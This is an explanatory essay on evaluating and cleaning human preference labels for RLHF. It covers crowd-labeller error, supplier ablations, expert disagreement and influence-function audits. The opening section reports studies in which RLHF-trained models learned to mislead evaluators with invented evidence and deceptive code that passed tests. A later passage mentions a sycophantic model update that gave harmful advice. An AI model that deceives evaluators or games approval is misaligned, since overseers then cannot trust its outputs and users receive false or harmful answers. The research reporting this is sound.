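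The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests the reward caused the problem rather than the training method.

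Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the QuALITY runs. The code cut each passage so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had worked without a time limit and with more information. Their labels may have been good, but a buyer who judged them by the resulting policy would have blamed the labellers for problems caused by the missing text.

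Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward using a newer model, Llama 3.1. They prompted it to reason before answering and gave the full passage to both Llama and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, Llama learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Supplying the full text therefore greatly improved accuracy, but they did not test separately whether the newer model or the new prompt had stopped the fall.

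They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they reran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but nobody has shown how much this contributed. The original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators cannot check long documents either. Either way, the experiment shows that approval can diverge from correctness when the reward cannot detect correctness. It provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF.

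*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later measured how misleading answers affected readers' decisions. Unverified claims and true but selective statements did similar harm before RLHF. Afterward, the harm from selective statements nearly doubled, while vague wording became less misleading. A test that only checked whether each statement was true would have missed the most harmful answers.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studied models trained to persuade. The models' fabrications became easier to spot during training, unlike the more convincing ones of 2024, but the models became worse at recognising them. An independent checker with access to the evidence might therefore catch such a model, while a test that relied on the model to check its own claims would become less reliable. The training rewarded persuasion directly, so these results may not apply to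 ordinary chatbots.

### Failures too rare to move the average

Even unbiased evaluators can miss a serious problem if they look only at an average. Suppose that 0.5% of the questions in a test come from people in a mental-health crisis, and that an update makes half of the answers to them harmful. The overall score falls by

$$0.005 \times 0.5 = 0.0025,$$

or 0.25 points. An improvement of 0.3 points on all the other questions would more than make up for it, and the average would rise.

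Making the test larger is an inefficient way to find such a failure. If the old and new models differ on 10% of questions, a test would need about 125,000 questions to detect a 0.25-point drop reliably, according to the formula for comparing two models on the same test. Twenty questions about mental-health crises would be enough, because about ten of the answers would be harmful, but a general sample of 200 questions has a 37% chance of including none of these.

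Even a small share of ChatGPT's users was many people, since the service had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update. If 0.5% of them had asked such a question in one week and half of those had received a harmful answer, 1.25 million people would have been affected. OpenAI has not published figures for how often the April update gave harmful advice. It acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

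Labels have the same problem. If a supplier's labellers get half of the crisis questions wrong and everything else right, their overall error rate is only 0.25%.

### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Having experts label the rare and dangerous cases may not be enough, because experts may disagree about what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four language models. After a 90-minute practice session with the scales, the psychiatrists independently rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and potential harm.

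The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses. Values below 0.40 count as poor. The factors ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers (how clearly a response explains the limits of what an AI can do) to 0.295 for active listening.

This low figure does not mean that the psychiatrists were careless, since the strictest and the most lenient each applied a clear standard. The strictest gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, and explained in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient gave only marks of 3, 4 and 5, and was satisfied if the response did not pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging their marks would produce a label that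 neither of them agreed with.

The psychiatrists disagreed especially widely about suicide and self-harm. Their ratings of responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts differed from their average by 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for responses about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although their figure for responses that might reinforce hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602.

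The psychiatrists' apparent reliability also depended on which model they were judging. Their ratings on boundaries differed from the average by 0.921 points for GPT-5 and 0.758 for Grok-4. A buyer who measured agreement on only one model's responses could therefore find the same experts more or less reliable depending on the model.

The study had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it shows that such disagreement can happen but not how common it is. Each psychiatrist rated each response once, so the researchers could not measure how consistently each would rate the same response. Preference labels might be more reliable than these ratings, because someone who is strict with both responses can still choose the better one. Choosing between responses would help little with boundaries, where the strictest psychiatrist gave almost every response the same rating.

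A developer who wants labels for such cases has to decide which standard to use, and the overall test score will give little guidance. If a mark below 3 counts as a failure, the strictest psychiatrist would fail at least 92% of the responses on boundaries and the most lenient would fail none. In a category that makes up 0.5% of a test, the choice between them would change the total by less than half a percentage point.

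## Buying and cleaning labels by the results of training runs

A company that buys labels can judge them by whether training on them improves its model, without deciding whose standard is right. Buyers appear to do this often, and researchers judge methods for cleaning labels the same way. There is a good argument for this approach, but it is much better at catching terrible labels than at ranking decent ones.

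### How companies bought data in 2026

Most of the detail comes from Chinese press reports that rely on unnamed people in the industry. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on China's trade in training data, reports that AI companies often check data by eye or try it on a very small model. One company may approve a batch after training on it while another rejects the same batch. Both this article and 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) report that buyers now run ablations (training with and without one supplier's data) and blacklist suppliers who do badly.

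Z Finance also describes an order for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming, at 50 yuan each. Each contractor took a cut and passed the work on, until students were doing it for 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. Since buyers usually inspect only 3% to 5% of an order, suppliers reportedly did the first 5% with great care and filled the rest using scripts. (The trick works only if the supplier can guess which items the buyer will inspect, so a random sample would defeat it.)

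No named source confirms the polished 5% or the blacklists, but several support other parts of the account. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at the American supplier Mercor, told 硅星人 that some datasets go to several buyers, so different companies can test the same data. In 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, an interview from October 2026, Yunzhong He of the supplier Scale AI says that buyers want different things and that quality is harder to guarantee with crowd workers. In *State of Data*, a conference talk, Cai (2026) reports that AI companies use 20 to 30 suppliers because they doubt that any one of them can maintain quality in large orders. Cai has a commercial interest, since he works with companies that want to sell their data.

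Much of what suppliers now sell is more elaborate than preference pairs. 硅星人 describes packages that contain a task, a simulated workplace and a way of scoring the result, sometimes with more than a hundred criteria written by experts. These criteria are still recorded human judgements, and buyers have to decide whether they are good. 投中网's *Kimi实习生开公司，估值快200亿了* (2026) reports that orders go through repeated acceptance checks and that buyers can reduce or cancel them.

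In *Llama 2*, its 2023 paper on its open models, Meta said that example answers from different suppliers for supervised fine-tuning could lead to markedly different model performance. It gave no figures and named no suppliers. Meta treated the differences as a reason to check the data directly, and its researchers reviewed 180 examples by hand.

### The case for judging labels by results

A buyer wants a better model, so even correct labels are worth little to the buyer if they don't improve it. Training also tests things that someone reading the labels can easily miss, such as whether the prompts cover the right skills and the new data adds anything to what the company already has.

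A training run also uses the whole order. Suppose a supplier delivers 100,000 preference pairs, with 90% of the labels correct in the first 5% and random labels in the rest. An inspector who reads only the first 5% will be satisfied, but only 52% of all the labels are correct. By the earlier calculation for random flips, the order is about as useful for training as 160 clean pairs, so a model trained on it would hardly improve. In Zhu and Kang's experiment with database queries, correcting 62% of the examples helped all five models, which shows that training results can reveal bad labels when there are enough of them.

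A supplier who filled the order with another model's judgements might still pass the test. Geng and colleagues got good results from a rule that labelled the larger model's response as the preferred one. A buyer who cares only about the score might accept such labels, but would be paying for expert work they could have replaced for very little money.

### Why buyers can disagree about the same batch

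If one company approves a batch of labels and another rejects it, both may be right about their own models, because their base models, training settings and existing data differ. Using a very small trial model adds another difference.

The order in which data arrives can also affect how much it raises a model's score. Suppose the score rises by 4 points each time the amount of training data doubles, and a company starts with 10,000 examples. It buys 10,000 more from one supplier and gains 4 points. It then buys 10,000 equally good examples from another supplier and gains only 2.3 points, because the total has grown by half instead of doubling.

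Ablations have the same problem when a company uses many suppliers. If 20 suppliers provided equal shares of the data in this example, leaving out one would lower the score by only 0.3 points. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds, a buyer would need about 44 runs with that supplier's data and 44 without it to detect the loss reliably. Every supplier could therefore look dispensable, even though the model would be useless without their combined work.

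Cai argues that datasets lose value as models improve, because examples that were once difficult no longer teach the models much. The labels are still as correct as they were, so a buyer who trains a newer model on them a year later and sees no gain has learned nothing about the labellers.

The results of a training run also don't show harm that its tests do not cover, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. The risk is greater when the supplier chooses the test. Cai describes suppliers who collect tasks that a model and an expert answer differently, publish them as a difficult benchmark, and then sell data to improve scores on it. In the 钛媒体 interview, He warns that producing large amounts of data similar to a benchmark may raise only the benchmark score. Yiyou Sun, a Berkeley researcher who helped build a test of professional tasks, is more optimistic, arguing that chasing a score brings real improvement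 if the tasks are useful. Sun may be right, but a buyer needs a test from someone other than the supplier to find out.

An independent benchmark can be faulty too. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, and that a check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4% of them.

### The luckiest of 20 suppliers

Suppose that 20 suppliers are equally good and a buyer trains one model on each supplier's labels. The scores will still differ because of the seed and other random variation. If that variation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ scores will on average exceed the mean by

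$$\sigma\, n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution.

| Number of equally good suppliers | Expected lead of the best-looking one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 30 | 2.04 |

If the standard deviation is 1 point, the top-scoring of 20 suppliers will appear about 1.9 points better than average and the lowest-scoring about 1.9 points worse. The buyer might give the top scorer a larger contract and blacklist the lowest scorer. If the buyer repeated both runs with new seeds, it should expect the two suppliers to score the same.

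Real suppliers do differ, but choosing the one with the best result still exaggerates the difference. Suppose the true effects of their labels have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 1 point. The supplier with the best result out of 20 will lead the average by about 2.1 points, of which only 0.4 will be due to its labels. Averaging four runs per supplier reduces the apparent lead to 1.3 points and raises the part due to the labels to 0.7, partly because the buyer is more likely to pick a good supplier.

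A buyer who blacklists suppliers permanently can lose good ones because of a single unlucky training run. Suppose that each supplier's labels improve the model by 1 point, and the buyer compares one run with the labels to one run without them, dropping any supplier whose labels show no gain. The difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a good supplier has a 24% chance of being dropped. On average, the buyer would drop nearly five of 20 good suppliers, while a supplier whose labels did nothing would have a 50% chance of staying.

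### Thirteen ways to clean preference data

Researchers who clean existing labels face a similar problem, because they rarely know which labels are wrong. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods by training models on the cleaned data. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, uses four public datasets: HH, UltraFeedback, SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2.

Ten of the methods form five pairs. Both methods in a pair flag the same kind of suspicious label, but one removes the comparison and the other flips its label. The other three methods only remove data. In the main experiment, the researchers first trained Llama3-8B to imitate the preferred responses and then trained it with DPO. GPT-4o compared each model's responses to 200 test prompts with those of a model trained on the original data, and a reward model that was not used in the cleaning scored the responses separately.

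The table gives the win-tie rate, the share of prompts on which the model trained on cleaned data won or tied, averaged over the four datasets:

| How the method flags a comparison | Removed | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Most of six reward models disagree with the label | 71.9% | 59.4% |
| The prompt helps to predict the two responses to unusually different degrees | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Reward models trained on the same data give the preferred response a low relative score | 66.5% | 58.0% |
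| GPT-4o disagrees with the label | 59.1% | 57.4% |
| All six reward models disagree with the label | 57.3% | 55.8% |

Removing the flagged labels gave a higher win-tie rate than flipping them in 14 of the 20 direct comparisons and a higher average reward in 16. Yeh and Li looked at 50 flagged comparisons from HelpSteer2 to find out why. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without information about the products. Both responses to these prompts tended to be generic or invented, so flipping the label did not help. Some of the flagged labels were correct, and flipping made them wrong.

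Flipping flagged labels gains little over removing them unless the method is right well over half the time. Suppose that 60% of the flagged labels are wrong. After flipping, 40% will be wrong, and by the earlier formula each flipped comparison will be worth about a twenty-fifth of a clean one, so removing them all loses almost nothing. If 95% of the flagged labels are wrong, each flipped comparison is worth about four-fifths of a clean one, and removing them would waste useful data. This may be why flipping did about as well as removal when all six reward models disagreed with the label.

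The results are less precise than they appear in the table. Each combination of method and dataset has one reported score, and a win-tie rate from 200 prompts has a standard error of about three percentage points. The methods in the second and third rows also had an advantage, because the researchers tried four amounts of cleaning and reported the best.

One result on SafeRLHF is hard to explain by label quality. Removing the comparisons on which all six reward models disagreed with the label lowered the average reward from 6.3 to 3.3, but removing those on which most of the models disagreed, a larger set that includes the first, raised it to 8.5.

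A win-tie rate can exceed 50% even when cleaning didn't help, because it counts ties as well as wins. If 30% of comparisons are ties and each model wins half of the rest, both models have a win-tie rate of 65%. Flipping labels gave a win-tie rate above 50% in 16 of 20 cases but lowered the average reward in 17. A researcher could therefore present flipping as a success or a failure, depending on which measure they chose.

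### Removal changes more than the labels

Removing a comparison from the dataset removes its prompt and both responses along with the label. It also makes the dataset smaller, which can affect how long the model should train. A better score after removal therefore does not show that the removed labels were wrong.

Tag-Cmp, one of the 13 methods, keeps the 6,000 prompts to which a tagging model assigns the most topics and intentions, without using the labels. It had the highest win-tie rates on HH (76%) and SafeRLHF (78%). On SafeRLHF, the best method that used the labels was one point behind, a difference of two prompts out of 200. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that Tag-Cmp had found labelling mistakes.

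Tag-Cmp's measured performance also depended on the base model. On HH, its win-tie rate was 76% with Llama3-8B. With phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft, the same selection gave a win-tie rate of 39.5%, meaning that the model trained on the selected data lost on most prompts. Removing comparisons by majority vote gave more consistent results, with a win-tie rate above 50% for all five base models on all four datasets.

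Flipping is a cleaner test of the labels because it leaves the prompts, responses and amount of data unchanged. Flipping the labels that contradicted most of the six reward models raised the average reward from 6.0 to 7.0 on HH but lowered it from 6.3 to 3.2 on SafeRLHF. The HH result suggests that the flipped labels included real mistakes, though the reward was computed by another reward model, which may score responses similarly to the six.

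The majority-vote removal method had the highest average reward on all four datasets but the highest win-tie rate on only one. One would expect this if reward models tend to give higher scores to the output of models trained on labels selected by other reward models, although the method also did well when GPT-4o was the judge. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known correct labels, they cannot measure how many mistakes a method found or how many sound labels it removed.

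### A quarter of the labels in HH

An earlier study from the same laboratory, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), compared the human labels in HH with a committee of eight highly rated reward models. None of the eight agreed with 7.1% of the labels, and only one to three agreed with another 18.7%. More than a quarter of the labels therefore conflicted with most of the committee, including 39% of the labels for harmlessness and 21% of those for helpfulness.

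The figure is not an error rate, though it is often mistaken for one. It is easier to interpret because three people then judged 160 of the comparisons again. They could rate both responses as good or both as bad, and they explained their answers. Some of the original labels were plainly wrong. In one case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the label favoured a response that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys.

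Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability:

- mistakes by the labeller
- questions that depend on personal taste
- different criteria for a good response
- different thresholds for the same criterion
- two harmful responses
- two irrelevant or inaccurate responses

Only the first is clearly a labelling error. It accounted for 64% of the cases in which the whole committee and at least two of the three people rejected the original label. Even if it accounted for 64% of all the labels the whole committee rejected, those errors would make up less than 5% of the dataset. The other labels surely include more mistakes, but the study does not support the claim that a quarter of HH's labels are wrong.

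Comparisons between two bad responses are a particular problem because the original labellers had to choose one. If both responses explain how to cheat in an exam, a more careful labeller cannot fix the comparison, because the fault lies in the responses and the forced choice.

The researchers used these findings to clean the dataset, flipping the labels that the whole committee rejected and removing the harmlessness comparisons with low agreement. On 100 prompts, a model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time against one trained on the original data. They also report that accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, with each model tested on its own version of the dataset. That gain is weak evidence, because cleaning a test set removes or reverses many of the labels that a model would have failed to predict.

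### Can reward models set the standard for people?

A committee of reward models is more reliable than a single one if its members make different mistakes. If eight models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they would all reject a correct label only about once in 390,000 comparisons, so a unanimous rejection would be almost conclusive evidence that the label is wrong. But if all eight are biased toward long responses, they could reject many correct labels together.

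The committee's reward models are unlikely to be independent, since developers often train reward models on the same public datasets. Yeh and colleagues also chose models with high scores on RewardBench, which may favour models that rate responses similarly. The three people's judgements provide some outside support for the committee's votes. They sided with the original label more often as more of the committee agreed with it, and often preferred the rejected response when none of the committee did. The votes therefore contain information about which labels are doubtful, but the check covered only 40 comparisons at each of four levels of agreement.

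Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, give a reason to be careful about which reward models a committee includes. They asked GPT-4 to judge each comparison in HH four times and discarded those on which it was evenly split, along with other faulty data. They then tested reward models used in earlier research. Beaver-7B agreed with GPT-4 on only 25% of one set of helpfulness comparisons, but on 62% and 66% of the other two. Random choices would have agreed about 50% of the time, so on the first set Beaver-7B must have been following a standard that was often the reverse of GPT-4's.

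The best model in the test, Starling-34B, agreed with GPT-4 on 74% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the part of the dataset. It therefore disagreed with GPT-4 about as often as the human labels disagreed with most of the committee, although the two figures come from different selections of data. GPT-4 may have been wrong in some of its disagreements with Starling, and the committee may likewise have been wrong in some of its disagreements with the human labels.

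Whether reward models can correct a label depends on what the label was meant to record. They may detect a factual error that a tired labeller missed. But if the label records what a particular group of people prefers, a committee of reward models cannot correct that preference, because it is the standard. For this reason, Yeh and colleagues kept many of the comparisons that depended on taste, and they suggest a more modest use of reward models, in which a person rechecks any label that all of the models reject.

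## Checking labels directly and isolating their effect in training

Reading a dataset can reveal faults that don't show up in training results. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4. Correct scores would have changed the preferred response in nearly half of the pairs, but people found the bug only by inspecting the data manually, months after its release.

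In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a model's performance "an indirect and noisy proxy" for label quality. One reason is that companies mix labels from many people and AI models before training, so even a precise score is little evidence of the quality of any one labeller's work. Checking labels without training a model avoids this problem.

### Expert review of a random sample

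A buyer can estimate the error rate by having experts label a random sample again. If they find 60 errors in 400 labels, the estimate is 15%, and the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{400}} = 0.035,$$

or 3.5 points either way. The margin is almost the same whether the order contains 5,000 labels or 500,000. Halving it takes four times as many reviews.

A sample with no errors also leaves some uncertainty about the true error rate. If 1% of all labels were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A buyer who finds no errors in 300 labels can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

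These calculations are valid only for a random sample. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, had people check the 100 most suspicious labels in part of HH and found that 47 were wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. Reviewing suspicious labels is a good way to find mistakes, but estimating the error rate from them would have overstated it more than threefold. The buyer should also draw the sample after delivery, so that the supplier cannot take extra care over the labels that experts will check.

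The sample can reveal patterns in the errors as well as the error rate. Random slips would favour the longer response in about half of the 60 errors, or in fewer if the better response is usually the longer one. If 45 of the errors favoured the longer response, the labellers would almost certainly be biased towards length. But 400 labels are too few to judge individual labellers. If one of 40 equally busy labellers answers at random and the others are wrong 15% of the time, the overall error rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points.

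Experts make mistakes too. If 15% of the labels are wrong and a reviewer is independently wrong on 10% of pairs, the reviewer will disagree with the label on 22% of pairs, because they disagree whenever exactly one of the two is wrong. The reviewer will therefore overestimate the error rate by 7 points. The majority of three such reviewers would be wrong on only 2.8% of pairs, and the estimate would fall to 17%. A third reviewer is needed only when the first two disagree, so checking 400 labels takes about 870 reviews instead of 1,200. If the reviewers share the labellers' mistakes, however, they will underestimate the error rate, and adding reviewers will not help.

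*RSI-Prime* (2026) describes an audit of this kind. Two people independently reviewed each of 400 randomly chosen decision records, and a third settled their disagreements. They accepted 390 of the quality judgements. One weakness is that the reviewers saw each judgement and the reasons for it before deciding whether to accept it.

In Wu's experiment, fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they noticed only 9% of the swaps. Their explanations for the swapped responses were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write. They thought they were defending their own choices, so the 9% figure may not apply to people who review someone else's. Still, reviewers should choose a response before they see the recorded label, and a plausible written explanation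 is weak evidence that a label is right.

### Hidden items and repeated items

Hidden items with known answers let a buyer check every labeller during the work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that the answers to these items must be certain and that the items must look like the rest of the work. Many surveys instead use obvious checks, such as "What is the third word on this page?", an example given in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023). A labeller can easily recognise this kind of question and answer it correctly while doing the real task badly.

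Liu, Cai and colleagues tested two kinds of hidden check items with 90 people. Some people saw ordinary-looking preference pairs with clear answers, and others saw items that told them which option to select. The researchers then compared how accurate people were on the rest of the work, depending on whether they got every hidden item right or missed at least one. The difference in accuracy was larger when the hidden items looked ordinary.

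The researchers suggest finding suitable pairs by choosing those on which a reward model is most confident and having experts check them. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with more than 90% of the human labels in the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred hidden items, because labellers can more easily defeat a check that uses very few.

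Hidden items need clear answers, so they measure attention better than they measure judgement. In the earlier example, the supplier's labellers got 5% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 16%. Hidden items drawn from the easy pairs would give an estimated error rate of only 5%. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes a way to include harder items. Three experts rated each one, and any rating between their lowest and highest counted as accurate. This allows for legitimate differences, but it is most lenient where the experts disagree most.

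Repeated items need no correct answer. The labeller sees the same pair twice, some time apart, and the buyer counts how often the choices match. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this with expert review in a simple model. A labeller judges a share $\eta$ of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest, so the two kinds of agreement are

$$P(\text{matches expert}) = \frac{1+c\eta}{2}, \qquad P(\text{matches own first answer}) = \frac{1+(1-\delta)\eta}{2}.$$

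Here $c$ measures how clear the preferences are and how much the labeller and the expert share them, and $\delta$ measures how inconsistent a careful labeller is.

Suppose 75% of people would prefer the same response in any given pair. Two careful people then agree 62.5% of the time, and $c$ is 0.25. If a labeller starts guessing on 20% of pairs, their agreement with the expert falls to 60%, and a buyer would need about 3,000 reviews to detect the change reliably. If careful labellers repeat their own choices 95% of the time, the same guessing lowers the repeat rate to 86%, and the buyer can detect the change with about 65 repeated pairs.

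Real labellers may be much less consistent than that. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a three-day retest in which people chose the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons, although a switch to "about the same" also counted as a change. If careful labellers repeated their own choices 68% of the time, a buyer would need about 1,300 repeated pairs to detect the same guessing.

Having people label the same pair twice cannot catch a consistent preference for longer responses, but reversing the order the second time will expose someone who always picks the response on the left. In a test reported in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later repeated ratings with the order reversed. Every repeat rating was within one point of the first. Agreement between people was low, with a Krippendorff's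 alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity, so much of their disagreement may have come from stable differences in standards.

### Does every label record a preference?

Agreement between labellers is easy to measure but hard to interpret. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They trace labelling problems to five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the labeller. Each can produce disagreement, but they need different remedies. For instance, clearer instructions can reduce ambiguity, but they cannot give a question of taste a single right answer.

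When one answer is rare, raw agreement can also be high while Cohen's kappa is low. In *PairPref* (2026), one person accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of items, but kappa was 0. A buyer should ask for both figures and for the number of items in the rarer category.

Ghafouri and colleagues, whose position paper argues that some labels record no real preference, propose four tests of whether a person gives consistent answers:

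- to the same item at different times
- to the same question in different words
- when the order of the options changes
- to different items about the same value

They applied the first two to existing data. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot conversations, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, someone gave 100 to one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another with nearly the same meaning. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

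The researchers also classified 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person had rated an identical exchange differently. They attributed 57% to the person having no opinion and 32% to preferences constructed on the spot. These percentages apply only to the selected cases, where ratings differed by at least 15 points, and not to the whole dataset. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether the exchange gave people anything to have a preference about.

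In PluriHarms, removing the less consistent people flipped the majority harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent people rated requests as more harmful. Removing people at random would also flip some judgements. For example, if ten people split six to four, removing five at random changes the majority 26% of the time. But random removal would not move the average rating by 13 points in one direction, as removing the less consistent people did.

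Part of that shift may come from the scale. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency filter may favour people who see harm in almost everything. Other raters may have changed their ratings because they were torn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth recording. If the labels are meant to represent a population, removing such people changes whose views they represent.

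A buyer should therefore treat disagreement between people differently from one person's contradictions. When people disagree but repeat their own answers, their labels may record real differences, which a developer can represent or settle by policy. In Apple's robot experiment, keeping only the pairs with high agreement worsened performance on two of three tasks. When one person's answers contradict each other, that is a reason to check the question before blaming the labeller. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model, which a controlled training comparison could test.

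### Changing only the labels

The cleanest comparison uses the same prompts and responses twice, once with the supplier's labels and once with labels from experts. Zhu and Kang came close to this when they corrected database queries. Each further step removes a particular confound:

| Step | Confound it removes |
|---|---|
| Keep the prompts and responses and change only the labels | Differences in the content or amount of data |
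| If a cleaning method removes pairs, remove equally many at random in another run | The effect of a smaller dataset |
| Train once on labels chosen by coin toss | Gains that do not depend on the labels |
| Flip known shares of the expert labels | A test too insensitive to detect errors |
| Repeat each run with several seeds | Luck |
| Use at least two base models | Abilities or weaknesses peculiar to one model |
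| Tune each dataset separately, with equally many attempts | Settings that happen to suit one dataset |
| Report results by category | Rare failures hidden by the average |
| Use judges who supplied no training labels and do not know which model is which | A bias shared by labellers and judges |

Researchers can flip a known share of labels at random to estimate how much label error a difference in scores represents. Suppose a model scores 2 points higher when trained on expert labels than on the supplier's, and flipping 10% of the expert labels at random also lowers its score by 2 points. The supplier's errors then do about as much harm as a 10% random error rate. If flipping 20% makes no difference, the test cannot detect a 20% random error rate, and equal scores for the two sets of labels are little evidence that the sets are equally accurate.

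The performance measure has to be sensitive enough to detect changes in label quality. Wu flipped labels in HH and trained two kinds of reward model, with five seeds for one and three for the other. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of labels were flipped. For the larger model, the gap halved at about 33%.

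It also matters which labels the experimenter flips. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward models lost almost all of their signal, but flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. In Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiments, errors on close pairs did no more harm than other errors, but the correct label was still more likely than the wrong one. Wu reversed every label in the group, which taught the models the wrong answer on close pairs.

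The training method must stay the same too. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces a version of DPO that gives less weight to labels the model contradicts. Judges preferred a policy trained this way, with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, over one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. A buyer who changed label supplier and training method at the same time could therefore mistake the worse labels for the better ones.

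Sometimes the labels cannot be the only difference between two training sets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports results for three labelling methods. Labellers who saw only the conversation and two responses improved a reward model by 0.4 points. Notes on the task and the qualities to look for raised the gain to 1.1 points, and search engines and AI models raised it to 3.2. The same people used all three methods, so they labelled different but similar pairs each time to keep their memory of earlier pairs from affecting their choices. Randomly assigning different people to the same pairs would have held the pairs constant but introduced differences between the groups.

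### Estimating the effect of one label

Training a new model without each label in turn would show what every label contributed, but 50,000 labels would take 50,000 runs. Influence functions estimate these effects from a single trained model. For pair $i$, Min and colleagues calculate

$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i.$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ describes how the loss on the pair changes as the model's parameters change. $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ does the same for the total loss on a small set of trusted labels, and $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A positive $I_i$ means that giving the pair more weight would increase the loss on the trusted labels. Removing the pair from a dataset of $n$ pairs would change that loss by about $-I_i/n$.

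The method can expose a wrong label because a label preferring response A and a label preferring response B push the gap between the two responses' scores in opposite directions, so if one label is harmful by this measure, the other is helpful.

Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 pairs from HH. In one experiment they flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another they flipped 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones. The method ranked a biased label as more harmful than an unbiased one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% by chance. Other methods of scoring labels reached about 60%. The calculation was also practical, taking about 11 hours for 100,000 pairs with compressed gradients.

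The accuracy of the ranking depends on the trusted labels. About 50 were enough, but when the researchers took them from another dataset, the figure for length fell from 80% to 62%. The choice of trusted labels also affects which other labels look suspicious. To detect a bias toward length, the researchers used examples in which the better response was short, and these could make a label look suspicious even when it rightly favoured a long response. Of the 100 most suspicious labels in the original data, 38 were correct and 15 were ties, so flipping all 100 would have corrected 47 labels and made 38 wrong.

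Other tests give reasons for caution about influence methods. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, then looked for the examples behind harmful responses. For one model, three influence methods ranked a harmful example first at least 92% of the time when half of the examples were harmful, but at most 7% of the time when only 8% were. A simple comparison of the model's internal representations still succeeded 98% of the time in the second case. The researchers blame approximations in the calculation, models that have not fully converged, and the weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour.

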